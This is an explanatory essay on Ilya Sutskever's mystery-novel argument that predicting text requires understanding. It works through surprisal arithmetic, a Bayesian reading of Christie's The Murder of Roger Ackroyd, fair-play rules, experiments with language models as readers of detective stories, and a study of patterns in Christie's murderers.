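# Guessing the culprit in a mystery novel: does predicting text require understanding?

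## The example and the argument it carries

The detective-novel example is a thought experiment about language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, described it in interviews in 2022 and 2023. On the last page of a mystery novel, the detective is about to say who committed the crime, and the next word is a name. Sutskever claims that a system able to predict that word well must have understood the novel.

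The example addresses a disagreement about what language models are. Developers first train the models only to predict text, and many people conclude that they hold nothing but statistics about which words tend to follow which. Sutskever thinks instead that a system has to learn what the text is about to predict it well enough.

### Prediction and its score

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Next-token prediction means giving a probability to every possible next token, based on the text so far. After "The butler opened the", the model might give "door" 60%, "letter" 5%, and "parliament" almost 0%.

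Scoring a prediction takes one formula. Find the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came, take its logarithm to base 2, and change the sign:

surprisal = −log₂(probability given to the token that came)

The answer is in bits. A token that had a probability of 100% costs nothing, and the cost grows as the probability shrinks.

Take a country house with six suspects. A model with nothing to go on gives each name one chance in six and pays 2.58 bits, whoever turns out to be guilty. A model that gives the right name 90% pays 0.15. (The sum ignores other ways the detective's sentence could continue, such as "none other than".)

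| Probability given to the culprit's name | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 3 | 1.58 |
| 1 in 6 | 2.58 |
| 2% | 5.64 |

The bottom row shows the loss for a model that puts 90% on an innocent suspect and splits the remaining 10% equally among the other five. This loss is more than twice that of a blind guess.

Over many predictions, a model does best under this formula by giving the probabilities that the evidence supports. If the clues make two suspects equally likely, giving each 50% results in a loss of 1 bit every time. Giving one 90% and the other 10% results in a loss of 0.15 bits half the time and 3.32 bits the other half, an average of 1.74 bits. So a model can predict the name well without settling on one suspect.

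Loss is the average surprisal over a body of text, and training lowers it. The model predicts the tokens in a stretch of text. A program then calculates how to change each of the model's internal numbers to make the real tokens slightly more probable, and adjusts them all accordingly. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The result is a base model, which has had no other training. Developers make assistants such as ChatGPT in a later stage, by training the base model to be helpful and to behave as they want. The loss they track is the base model's, and Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the later stage.

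### Sutskever's two tellings

The earlier telling is in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, a podcast episode of 27 October 2022. The host, Spencer Greenberg, asked what connects predicting with understanding. Sutskever gave what he called "an intuitive argument", followed by the example of the novel. His standard for success was fairly low. A really good system would have a good guess about the name, and "might narrow it down to three choices or two choices". In the table's terms, that is 1.58 bits or 1 bit. He supported the idea by analogy with people, who can often guess the culprit if they pay close attention and think about it a lot.

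He then stated his conclusion twice, the second time more strongly. He first said that predicting the name well "would suggest" that the network had understood something very significant about the novel, which makes a right guess a sign of understanding. A moment later he said that nobody can guess the detective's words without going deep into the book's meaning, which makes understanding necessary for a right guess.

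Greenberg proposed that understanding and prediction are two aspects of the same thing. Sutskever agreed, but cautioned that understanding is "a bit of a nebulous concept" and that it is hard to say what it would mean to have it, whereas anyone can measure how well a network predicts. When Greenberg added that prediction turns understanding into something engineers can optimise, Sutskever answered "Precisely." But if prediction is simply how we measure understanding, the two go together by definition, and the novel is no longer evidence that they do. The example supports the argument only if understanding is something more than a prediction score.

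The example was also purely a thought experiment. Sutskever explained in the same episode that GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, predicted each word from about 2,000 words of preceding text. It could not have used a whole novel to predict a word on the last page.

Sutskever told the story again on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (Thompson, 2023) gives an edited transcript. Huang asked what made GPT-4 better than ChatGPT. Sutskever replied that perhaps the most important difference was that GPT-4's base model predicted the next word more accurately. He said that the better a network predicts text, the more it understands it, granted that this might not be intuitive, and used the novel as an analogy. This time he left out the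 two or three choices and the caveat about a nebulous concept, and instead presented understanding as a matter of degree that keeps increasing as predictions improve.

According to the time-coded machine transcript, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO)* (2023), Huang interjected the punchline, "Predict that word", and Sutskever repeated it approvingly. Huang also brought up reasoning. He remarked that people say deep learning will not lead to reasoning, yet to predict the murderer's name a system would have to weigh all the characters, their strengths, weaknesses and intentions, and that takes "a fair amount of reasoning". He then asked how the model had learned to reason.

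Sutskever qualified the compliment. He said that reasoning is not a very well-defined concept, but that one could try defining it as the ability to think a little further about something and get a better answer. By that standard the networks were limited, though asking them to "think out loud" might help. Their reasoning was not yet at the level of some of their other abilities, but he thought it fairly likely that ordinary progress would improve it. NVIDIA's own write-up, *AI Opener* (2023), similarly reports his view that the term is hard to define and that the capability may still lie ahead.

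Retellings tend to blur who said what. *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?*, a project blog, joins Huang's sentence about reasoning to Sutskever's words and credits Sutskever with both. The example has also spread to a children's lesson, Hi, Bot's *Language models guess the next piece*, which has pupils think about what they would need to understand to guess the last word of a mystery novel.

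The earliest telling found so far is Sutskever's, from October 2022, though he may not have invented the example then. Its ingredients are certainly older. *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* (2025) cites 2018 work by Frermann and colleagues that already used detective fiction to test machine understanding. The general idea had guided OpenAI since its early days, under the name of compression.

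The link between prediction and compression is exact. A good code uses about −log₂(p) bits for an event of probability p, so the total surprisal of a text is roughly the size of the file that a compressor could produce using the predictor. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's current chief scientist, therefore treats "compressor" and "predictor" as equivalent terms in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Sutskever told Huang that a system which compresses data really well must extract the hidden secrets in it, and he pointed to an experiment. Before the first GPT, OpenAI trained a small network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The researchers found a single artificial neuron in the network that tracked whether the review was favourable. A reviewer's mood affects what the reviewer writes next, so keeping track of it lowers the loss.

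A murderer's guilt in a mystery is like a reviewer's mood in a review, because both are hidden facts that shape the visible words. But the reviewer's mood shows in sentence after sentence, while a mystery writer tries hard to keep the murderer's guilt from showing at all until the reveal, when the book first names the culprit.

### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, which undermines the common objection that a model trained on human writing can at best become as clever as the humans who wrote it. The author of a detective novel doesn't have to solve the mystery, because she chooses the murderer and lays the clues accordingly. A model predicting the murderer's name has only the pages before the reveal and must infer the answer from the clues.

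In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) asks whether the difficulty of predicting all the text on the internet is capped by the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever writes the entry "10,403, 101, 103" only needs to multiply 101 by 103. Someone predicting the entry from left to right sees 10,403 first and has to factor it to predict the rest, which gets much harder as the primes get longer. Yudkowsky concludes that the task GPTs are trained to do is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

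A medical example comes closer to the novel. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, presents it and credits Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors are writing case histories of patients with a disease that nobody understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later runs a fever, which the doctor can record without any insight. But suppose a system has to predict "spikes a fever" from the bats and the cough. A weak model can do this with some accuracy because "cough" and "fever" often occur near each other. To keep improving, the post argues, a network must at some point develop something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors didn't have.

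In the medical example, nobody knows the answer beforehand. The disease causes the fever and the doctor only records it, so a predictor could in principle learn something about the world that no writer in its training data knew. A mystery novelist, by contrast, knows the answer from the start and arranges the evidence around it. Both cases show the same asymmetry, but the medical one also shows a weakness in the argument, because a predictor can be right some of the time simply by associating coughs with fevers.

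The difficulty of a task does not show that any given system has mastered it. A perfect score is out of reach on most prediction tasks, including predicting what GPT-4 will write, and the ability a perfect score would require does not show how capable a model is. *Process vs. Product*, an essay sceptical that general AI is near, adds a reason for doubt. Models are trained on finished text, not on the process of writing it. For a mystery, that means no plot outline, no timetable of who was in the library at nine, and no discarded draft with a different murderer. The model has to learn to infer how the story was constructed without seeing anyone construct one.

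Saying that a model is "just predicting the next word" doesn't establish whether it understands the novel. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that the phrase confuses what shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, rewarding a network for good predictions doesn't determine how it makes them. It could be following the clues, or doing something much less impressive that happens to score well.

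### The argument in four premises

Sutskever never laid his argument out in steps. Written as premises, it looks like this:

1. The clues fix the name. The text before the reveal contains enough to single out the culprit, or at least to narrow the field a good deal.
2. No cheaper route gives the same prediction. A system that does not work from the clues cannot do as well.
3. Training rewards getting it right. Lowering the loss pushes a model towards whatever process produces the right name.
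4. A system that gets the name right by inference from the clues understands the novel, at least in the respects that the inference draws on.

Mystery writers have a rule, called fair play, that is supposed to guarantee that the clues are enough to identify the culprit. A real novel, such as Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, can show how far they are. This matters because the clues limit how well a model can predict the name. If everything before the reveal leaves two suspects equally likely, a model's average loss on the name can't go below 1 bit, however well it understands the book. A model that regularly did better than the clues allow would be using other information.

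A model could name the culprit without reasoning from the evidence in the story in two obvious ways. It could use hints from the genre's conventions, an author's habits or the wording of a scene, which are not evidence inside the story. It could also have memorised the answer, since the novel or a discussion of its ending may have been in the training data. Either could yield the right name at low surprisal, so the argument depends heavily on the premise that no easier route exists. Sutskever's appeal to human readers does little to support that premise, because people who guess the murderer also use what they know about detective stories.

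There is little doubt that training rewards a correct name. In the country house example, moving from a blind guess to 90% saves 2.43 bits. It is less clear how much that saving matters when the name is a single token in a long book. Whether inference amounts to understanding is also as much a philosophical question as an engineering one. Someone who thinks that understanding requires experience of the world will say it does not, however well the model identifies culprits. The philosopher Ned Block raised a related worry by imagining a machine that gives sensible answers by looking them up. His machine performs no inference, so it does not contradict the premise as stated, but it suggests that we can conclude little from a correct name alone.

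Novels, benchmarks built from mysteries, calculations about training, and studies of models' internals can each test one or more of these premises. A model might fail to meet one premise and still meet the others, but the argument needs all four.

### Three conclusions

People draw conclusions of quite different strength from the example, often without noticing which one they have drawn.

The argument's most modest conclusion is that success would be evidence of understanding. This holds even if the premises have considerable problems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system which follows the clues names the culprit in 80% of novels, while one which guesses blindly among six suspects does so in 17%. One correct name then multiplies the odds that a system is following the clues rather than guessing by nearly five. If the alternative is instead a system that exploits the genre's conventions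 and is right 40% of the time, the same correct name only doubles the odds. Such shortcuts weaken the evidence, but they eliminate it only if they work as well as inference from the clues.

A bolder conclusion is that success requires understanding. Sutskever draws it when he remarks that one cannot guess the detective's words without going deep into the meaning. For this conclusion, the premise about simpler routes must hold without exception. A single system that reliably named murderers by a trick would refute it, though the modest conclusion could still hold for other systems.

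The most ambitious claim is that lower loss in general means more understanding. Sutskever told Huang this about GPT-4. It covers far more than murderers' names, because loss is an average over every kind of token, including commas, clichés and the second halves of long words. The mystery novel example supports this claim only if improvements in loss come in large part from tokens like the culprit's name, where better prediction requires a better grasp of the text.

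Pachocki proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity and use the comparison to inform shared safety standards. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A blind choice among six suspects has a perplexity of 6.) His reasoning is similar to Sutskever's, though he writes of intelligence rather than understanding. OpenAI has published the figures for 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. If lower loss means more understanding, the newest base models should have gained a great deal of it in a short time.

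However, loss does not capture everything a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same but whose capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of training applied after pretraining. This is consistent with the claim that lower loss brings more understanding, because the claim allows for other sources of understanding. But two models with the same average loss per token could still differ in how often they identify the murderer, particularly if one has learned to write out its reasoning before it answers.

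## The Murder of Roger Ackroyd: do the clues fix the name?

In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926), the narrator is the murderer. The clues point to him, but readers are less likely to suspect him because they are used to trusting narrators. This makes the novel a demanding test of the premise that the text before the reveal is enough to identify the culprit.

The narrator is James Sheppard, the doctor in an English village. Mrs Ferrars, a widow, has just killed herself. Roger Ackroyd, a rich man who was secretly engaged to her, invites Sheppard to dinner and tells him in the study that she had poisoned her husband and that somebody had been blackmailing her over it. The evening post then brings a letter in which she promises to name the blackmailer. Ackroyd stops reading before the name and asks to be alone, and Sheppard goes home. Later that night a telephone call brings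 him back. He and Parker, the butler, break down the study door and find Ackroyd stabbed and the letter gone. Most people suspect Ackroyd's stepson, Ralph Paton, who needs money and has disappeared. Hercule Poirot, a retired detective living in the village, takes the case, and Sheppard accompanies him and writes an account of the investigation. Sheppard was the blackmailer, and he killed Ackroyd to keep him from finding out.

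### The evidence against Dr Sheppard

Much of the evidence is in the fourth chapter, titled *Dinner at Fernly* in Standard Ebooks' edition. Sheppard reports that the letter arrived at 8.40, that he left Ackroyd at 8.50, and that the church clock struck nine as he passed the gates. The conversation he records after the letter arrived would have taken about a minute, as CrimeReads points out in a clue-by-clue reading of the novel, which leaves nine minutes in the study unexplained. The walk to the gates takes five minutes, so another five are missing there. In the same chapter he arrives carrying a black bag and opens the display table that later turns out to be the source of the murder weapon, a dagger. He also tells Ackroyd that he has latched the study window, and nobody checks.

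Sheppard says that Parker telephoned to tell him of the murder, but Parker denies it. In chapter 25 of the Standard Ebooks edition, *The Whole Truth*, Poirot asks what the call achieved. Ackroyd had given orders that nobody should disturb him, so without the call the household would probably not have found the body until the next morning. The call let the murderer choose when the body was found and be there when it happened.

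A moved chair suggests why that mattered. Parker noticed that somebody had pulled a high-backed armchair out from the study wall, and that it was back in its place when the police came. While it was out, it hid a small table from anyone in the doorway. Poirot infers that the murderer had to leave something on the table for a while after the murder and then remove it quickly.

The missing object is a dictaphone, a machine for recording and playing back speech, which Ackroyd had recently bought. Witnesses heard his voice in the study at half past nine, when Sheppard was at home. If they heard a recording, Ackroyd could already have been dead, and being at home at that time does not clear Sheppard. The murderer must have known about the machine, been able to make it start by itself, and had something big enough to carry it away in.

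Sheppard's own prose supplies further clues. He writes "I did what little had to be done" about the few minutes he spent alone with the body, when he was putting the dictaphone in his bag and pushing back the chair. In the final chapter, his confession (titled *Apologia* in the Standard Ebooks edition), he is rather proud of how he described leaving the study. He says that every sentence is true, but that a row of stars in the right place might have made somebody wonder about the missing ten minutes. He comes closer to lying when he shakes his head after Poirot asks whether he moved the chair. CrimeReads charitably suggests that the gesture could express bewilderment.

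Some of the evidence against Sheppard comes late. Readers learn that he has a workshop and likes tinkering with machines only about three-quarters of the way through the book, which CrimeReads thinks is too late. The best evidence comes after Poirot has accused him. In chapter 26 (*And Nothing but the Truth* in Standard Ebooks' edition), Poirot produces a telegram from a ship's steward, one of Sheppard's patients, confirming that he telephoned Sheppard from the station at Sheppard's own request. Sheppard mentions only in his confession that Ackroyd had given him the dictaphone to repair. Before the reveal, a reader has a strong circumstantial case against Sheppard but no proof.

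### How a careful reader's suspicions move

Bayes' rule shows how such a case builds up. It multiplies each suspect's probability before a clue by the likelihood of the clue, meaning how probable the clue would be if that suspect were guilty. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

The likelihoods below are invented and cover only five suspects. Geoffrey Raymond is Ackroyd's secretary, and Major Blunt is a friend staying in the house. Each likelihood is conditional on the earlier clues, because the clues are not independent.

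| Clue | Paton | Parker | Raymond | Blunt | Sheppard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints from Paton's shoes; Paton vanishes | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The telephone call | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Moved chair, missing dictaphone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Ten minutes for a five-minute walk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Parker scores low on the phone call because, as the butler, he would be in the house whenever anyone found the body. Paton also scores low because a man on the run gains nothing from an early discovery.

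Suppose the reader starts with 4% on Sheppard, because he is the narrator and has an alibi, and 24% on each of the others. The footprints then give Paton a weight of 24 × 0.6 = 14.4, Parker, Raymond and Blunt 2.4 each, and Sheppard 0.4. The total is 22, so Paton's share is 65%. Repeating the step for the other clues gives these probabilities:

| After | Paton | Parker | Raymond | Blunt | Sheppard |
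|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% | 4% |
| Footprints | 65% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 2% |
| Telephone call | 19% | 6% | 32% | 32% | 11% |
| Chair and dictaphone | 3% | 2% | 24% | 24% | 47% |
| Ten-minute walk | 1% | 1% | 7% | 7% | 84% |

The leading suspect changes from Paton to Raymond and Blunt, and then to Sheppard. If Poirot named the murderer at the end of this sequence, the reader's surprisal would be 0.24 bits, compared with 5.8 bits just after the footprints.

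The result depends heavily on how likely the reader thinks Sheppard is before seeing the clues. Together, the four clues multiply the odds on him by about 130. A reader who trusts narrators enough to start him at 0.1% will end at only 11%, a loss of 3.1 bits. Someone who hasn't read the book and guesses blindly among five suspects loses only 2.3 bits, even though the first reader interpreted every clue correctly. A reader who starts Sheppard at zero can never suspect him, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

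The likelihoods are debatable too. Poirot argues that nobody would dawdle on such a chilly night, but Sheppard says the evening was so fine that he preferred to walk. If an innocent man might have strolled to the gates, the last clue deserves less weight.

How much inference the prediction requires also depends on where in the novel the model makes it. Sutskever has the model predict the name just as the detective is about to say it. By that point in *Ackroyd*, Poirot has spent a chapter reasoning aloud. He has listed the four people who reached the study before the police and has cleared Parker. His last paragraph describes someone who was at Paton's inn that day, understands machinery, had a container "such as a black bag", and was briefly alone in the study. A model only needs to match this description to a character. The wording also helps, because Poirot says "Dr. Sheppard" and Sheppard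 is the only doctor among the suspects. Most of the remaining uncertainty is therefore in predicting "Dr.", and the surname is almost certain once the title is given. Predicting the culprit a few chapters earlier would require far more of the inference that the example is supposed to demonstrate.

### The rules of fair play

In the 1920s, detective novelists drew up rules on what information readers should get. *Twenty Rules for Writing Detective Stories* (Van Dine, 1928) requires the author to state every clue plainly and give the reader the same opportunity as the detective to solve the mystery. The culprit must be identified by logical deduction, not by coincidence or an unmotivated confession. As a test, Van Dine proposes that a reader who rereads the book after learning the solution should find that the clues pointed to the culprit all along. If a story passes, he argues, some readers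 will always solve it before the last chapter.

Ronald Knox, a priest who wrote detective stories, published ten rules for the genre soon afterwards and later reprinted them with comments. Under the eighth rule in *Detective Story Decalogue* (Knox, 1939), the detective must show the reader each clue as soon as he finds it. Under the ninth, the detective's slow-witted friend, the "Watson", must not hide his thoughts. Under the first, the criminal must appear early in the story but must not be anyone whose thoughts the reader has followed.

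Sheppard breaks the first and ninth of Knox's rules, but the novel came out before anyone had published formal rules. Knox admits that "some remarkable performances by Mrs. Christie" make the first rule hard to state, and suggests instead that the author must not imply that the criminal is mystified. Even this version is awkward for *Ackroyd*, because shortly before the reveal Sheppard writes that he is puzzled and that Poirot is on the wrong track. In his confession, he says that some things in the case really did puzzle him.

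The novel fares better under Van Dine's second rule, which allows the author no tricks on the reader except those that the criminal legitimately plays on the detective. In chapter 7 of the Standard Ebooks text, Ackroyd's niece Flora asks Poirot to take the case and wants Sheppard to explain the circumstances, because he knows more than she does. Poirot, like the reader, gets his first account from the murderer, with the same omissions.

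The rules were meant to make mysteries solvable from their clues, but they also let readers predict the culprit without using them. Van Dine forbids authors to make a servant the culprit, because that would be too easy, and wants someone who would not normally come under suspicion. A reader who knows this rule can lower the probability that Parker, the butler, stabbed Ackroyd, even though the rule changes none of the evidence in the study at Fernly Park. Van Dine's rule and Knox's first rule are both convention cues, and Knox's leads the reader away from the murderer in *Ackroyd*.

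### Readers who use only the clues, and readers who use more

Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, give fair play a mathematical definition. The paper is a revision of their *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* from 2025, and *Ackroyd* is its running example. They treat a reader as a function that takes the story so far and returns a probability for each suspect, and they compare several kinds:

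| Reader | Information used | How well it reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gullible | Clues only | Takes them at face value |
| Brilliant | Clues only | As well as possible |
| Experienced | The text, plus knowledge of the genre or of earlier stories | Varies |
| Know-it-all | The text, plus full knowledge of how such stories get written | As well as possible |

Real readers fall between the gullible reader and the know-it-all. Unlike a detective inside the story, they can notice an author's habits, or see that few pages remain and a solution must be close.

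A language model also works from the text, so it has access to everything the experienced reader uses. The know-it-all reader considers every way the story could continue and adds up the probabilities of the continuations in which a given suspect is guilty. A perfect next-token predictor would assess the suspects the same way, if it could work through all the continuations. Training on prediction therefore pushes the model towards the know-it-all reader, while Sutskever's argument requires it to resemble the brilliant reader.

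Wagner and colleagues state when the two come to the same thing. At each step of the story they measure how much closer a reader has come to the truth, on average over the stories that an author might write. They call the condition clue sufficiency, and it holds if the brilliant reader's progress stays close to the know-it-all's at every step:

|progress of brilliant reader − progress of know-it-all reader| ≤ a small number

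In a story like this, knowing the author's habits adds almost nothing to an ideal reading of the clues. This condition, clue sufficiency, can hold even when the clues don't identify the culprit before the reveal. For example, they might leave two suspects equally likely, with the know-it-all reader unable to separate them either. The clues fix the name only if the brilliant reader also ends up close to certain.

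The paper's main theorem explains why a mystery is hard to write. It uses three quantities, all of them averages:

- Clue effectiveness is the brilliant reader's total progress since the beginning, when every suspect was equally likely.
- Strong surprise is how much worse a given reader's predictions have become than a blind guess.
- The intelligence gap is the difference between the brilliant reader's progress and that of the given reader.

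The theorem says:

strong surprise + clue effectiveness ≤ intelligence gap

or, in the paper's symbols, δ_surprise + Δ_coh(i) ≤ Δ_intel(i, M), where M is the reader and i is the number of paragraphs read.

With four suspects, every reader starts with an expected surprisal of 2 bits. Suppose the clues lower the brilliant reader's to 0.5, a gain of 1.5, while red herrings raise another reader's to 3, 1 bit worse than guessing. The gap between them is 2.5 bits, the sum of 1.5 and 1. A reader who interprets the clues as well as possible has no gap, so if the clues are good, the ending can't strongly surprise that reader. The theorem concerns averages, so such a reader will still be wrong about some books. But an author who wants the clues to point clearly to the murderer and the ending to be a shock needs a reader who misses something.

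Wagner and colleagues argue that one person can find an ending both shocking and logical because the reveal changes the reader. Knowing the solution, the reader goes back over the clues and sees what the brilliant reader saw, as when someone returns to the ten-minute walk in *Ackroyd*. Wagner and colleagues also warn that an ending may feel solvable in hindsight even when the clues never supported it. Van Dine's test of rereading the book has this weakness, and so does any list of likelihoods drawn up by somebody who already knows that Sheppard did it.

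### Tests on Poirot and Holmes

Wagner and colleagues drew the curves for *Ackroyd* to illustrate the theory and did not use the novel in their experiments. For data on published fiction, they used ten Poirot stories from Christie's *Poirot Investigates* and nine Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, each divided into about 25 sections.

OpenAI's o3-mini played the gullible reader. Its instructions were to treat the events as real and to ignore what the writer might be up to. The surprise score is the share of sections after which its favourite suspect was the wrong one. It came to 0.642 for the Poirot stories and 0.342 for the Holmes stories, which fits Christie's reputation for misdirection. (o3-mini may have remembered some of these stories, in which case it was less gullible than intended.)

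The researchers also recruited 20 people, who read section by section and chose among four suspects each time. They covered five of the Poirot stories and six of the Holmes stories. The fair-play score is their accuracy minus the gullible reader's accuracy on the same stories:

| | People right | Gullible reader right | Fair-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poirot (5 stories) | 66.1% | 33.6% | 0.325 |
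| Holmes (6 stories) | 75.1% | 68.5% | 0.067 |

Participants did much better than a naive reader on Christie's stories and barely better on Conan Doyle's. This is some evidence that Christie's clues help careful readers identify the culprit, although the accuracy figures include sections after the reveal, when everybody knows the answer. The participants may also have used their knowledge of the genre. The average participant was still wrong about a third of the time, so the results don't show that the clues were enough to identify the culprit.

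Three of the six Holmes stories and none of the five Poirot stories failed the paper's solvability test based on human guesses. Wagner and colleagues label the failures *deus ex machina*, meaning that the solution arrives from nowhere. The label seems too harsh, because a story fails if people beat the gullible reader by less than one section in 25, which also happens when the culprit is so obvious that both get it right. Both readers were highly accurate on the Holmes stories, which suggests that obvious culprits are at least part of the explanation.

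Testing directly whether a story's clues are sufficient requires the know-it-all reader. That means collecting many alternative endings from the story's author, which is impossible for Conan Doyle but possible for a language model. Wagner and colleagues had language models write 25-paragraph mysteries, then had the same models continue them repeatedly from various points and counted how often each suspect turned out to be guilty. Many of the stories were poor mysteries. In six of the ten by Llama-3.3-70B and four of the ten by GPT-4o, the know-it-all reader had no meaningful advantage over the gullible one.

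The experienced reader, Google's Gemini-3-flash, also worked only on AI-written stories. Before predicting the culprit, it received between zero and nine earlier stories by the model that wrote the mystery. It had much of its advantage over people even without earlier stories. On the 54 stories that people had also read, its average fair-play score was 0.156 with no earlier stories and 0.178 with nine, compared with 0.127 for people and 0.242 for the know-it-all. It beat people on the stories of five of the ten models and lost on the other five.

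A reader with no earlier stories still counts as experienced because its prompt disclosed that a language model had written the mystery, that one character was a distractor, and that the clues would point to the distractor until the end. Knowing this, a reader can do well by finding the most suspicious character and choosing someone else. Some of the stories were predictable in an even cruder way, because Gemini-1.5-pro named the culprit Blackwood in nine stories out of ten. A predictor that had learned this would lower its loss without considering who had a motive.

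Knowledge of the genre can also mislead readers. In Conan Doyle's "The Man with the Twisted Lip", a respectable man, Neville St. Clair, vanishes, and the police arrest a beggar, Hugh Boone. People did worse than the gullible reader on this story. Wagner and colleagues suggest that people expected a twist and so dismissed the obvious suspect, who was the right answer.

This explanation has a problem. The experiment counts Boone as the culprit and St. Clair as an innocent distractor, but in Conan Doyle's story they are the same man. St. Clair has been begging in disguise for a living, and nobody has killed him. A participant who worked this out could reasonably have chosen "Neville St. Clair" and scored zero. Christie's "The Disappearance of Mr. Davenheim", one of the five Poirot stories that people read, has the same problem, because the missing banker and the petty thief Billy Kellett are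 one person listed as two suspects. Even in a carefully designed experiment, a reader can understand who did it without predicting the expected name.

### Other culprits for the same evidence

Some critics doubt that clues can ever single out one culprit. Marty Roth, a literary scholar whom Wagner and colleagues cite, argues that fair play is an illusion because the author has fixed the outcome in advance. Anthony Berkeley's novel *The Poisoned Chocolates Case* (1929) raises the same doubt. In it, the six members of a crime club each present a convincing solution to the same murder, and all but the last are overturned by another member. Other writers have since added more solutions. A reader can tell that the second solution will fail because most of the book is still to come, without using any evidence about the murder.

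Berkeley designed his plot to have several solutions. Christie did not, but the French literature professor Pierre Bayard found another culprit in her novel. In *Qui a tué Roger Ackroyd?* (1998), he argues that the killer is Caroline, Dr. Sheppard's sister, and that Sheppard takes the blame to protect her. Sheppard narrates the book and misleads the reader throughout, so his confession may also be false. Bayard even proposes that Christie subconsciously knew Caroline was guilty.

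The steward's telegram is evidence against Bayard's theory that Caroline is the murderer. Sheppard arranged the call before he went to dinner, which looks like a murderer's plan and not a brother's attempt to cover up afterwards. Most readers would also say that Christie decides what happened in her novel, and that she chose Sheppard. But the telegram and the confession both come after Poirot has named him. Up to that point, Bayard only needs to show that the text allows Caroline to be the murderer, which is much easier to defend.

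Suppose Bayard is completely right about the evidence. A model that agreed with him might give Caroline 90% and her brother, the doctor, 5%. When Poirot named the doctor, the model's loss would be 4.3 bits, and training would adjust it to make the doctor more probable next time. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the words Christie wrote. **A predictor has to name the person the author chose, even if the evidence points more strongly to someone else.** In an ideal fair-play mystery they are the same person. In other mysteries they can differ, and then a model that judges the evidence better will be worse at predicting the name.

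Charles Dickens died in 1870 with *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* about half finished, and other writers have supplied various endings. Wagner and colleagues use the novel to explain the limits of their know-it-all reader, which could give the right probability to each possible ending and still not know which one Dickens had in mind. The novel is an extreme case, since Dickens may not have written the decisive clues before he died. A finished novel should leave less uncertainty, but any that remains concerns the author's choice. A model can reduce it by learning what kind of person Christie usually makes the murderer.

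## The Christie formula: predicting the killer from conventions

In 2015, the British television channel Drama commissioned a panel to look for patterns in what kind of person Christie usually makes the murderer. The channel was about to broadcast two weeks of Christie adaptations for the 125th anniversary of her birth. If such patterns are strong enough, a model can predict the culprit without weighing any evidence, and the premise that there is no easier way to do so is false.

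### What the panel reported

The panel included two academics, James Bernthal of the University of Exeter and Dominique Jeannerod of Queen's University Belfast, and a data analyst, Brett Jacob. They analysed 27 books, including *Death on the Nile* and *Murder on the Orient Express*, according to The Independent's *Agatha Christie*. They recorded the setting, the main means of transport, the cause of death and how often each chapter mentions the killer. They also ran the first mentions of the killer through a sentiment-analysis program, which rates how positive or negative the wording is.

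The channel's press release, Taylor Herring's *How to spot whodunnit*, lists the findings. These are the main ones:

- In a country house, there is a 75% chance that the killer is a woman.
- Cars and other land vehicles point to a woman, and boats and aircraft to a man.
- Strangling points to a man, sometimes with a female accomplice.
- Most killers are the victim's spouse or blood relative.
- The killer almost always appears in the first 20% of the book.
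- Christie's wording is more negative about female killers than about male ones.

ScienceAlert reported that the researchers had produced an algorithm that reliably guesses the culprit, but noted that they had looked at only 27 of Christie's 83 books. The press release contains no such algorithm. It gives no way to combine the cues into a probability for each suspect and mentions no attempt to predict the killer in a book outside the sample.

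A test on other books matters because a pattern in 27 novels may be a coincidence. The panel could group its few books in many ways, and one of its findings covers only novels in which Poirot investigates a stabbing. The release doesn't give the number of country-house novels. If there were eight, 75% means that six had female killers. A fair coin lands heads at least six times in eight throws about one time in seven.

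In *Ackroyd*, the victim dies in a country house, so the formula predicts that the killer is probably a woman, but the killer is a man, Dr. Sheppard. The panel also found a correlation between killers who are doctors and victims who are stabbed or strangled, which does fit Sheppard. But if *Ackroyd* was one of the 27 books, it contributed to that correlation, so it can't be used as evidence that the correlation works.

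### Killers compared with innocent suspects

The release also doesn't report how common each feature is among innocent characters. The killer may almost always appear in the first fifth of the book, but this helps a reader only if innocent suspects tend to appear later, and in a detective story most of them appear early too. The finding about negative wording compares female killers with male killers, so it doesn't show whether such wording distinguishes female killers from innocent women.

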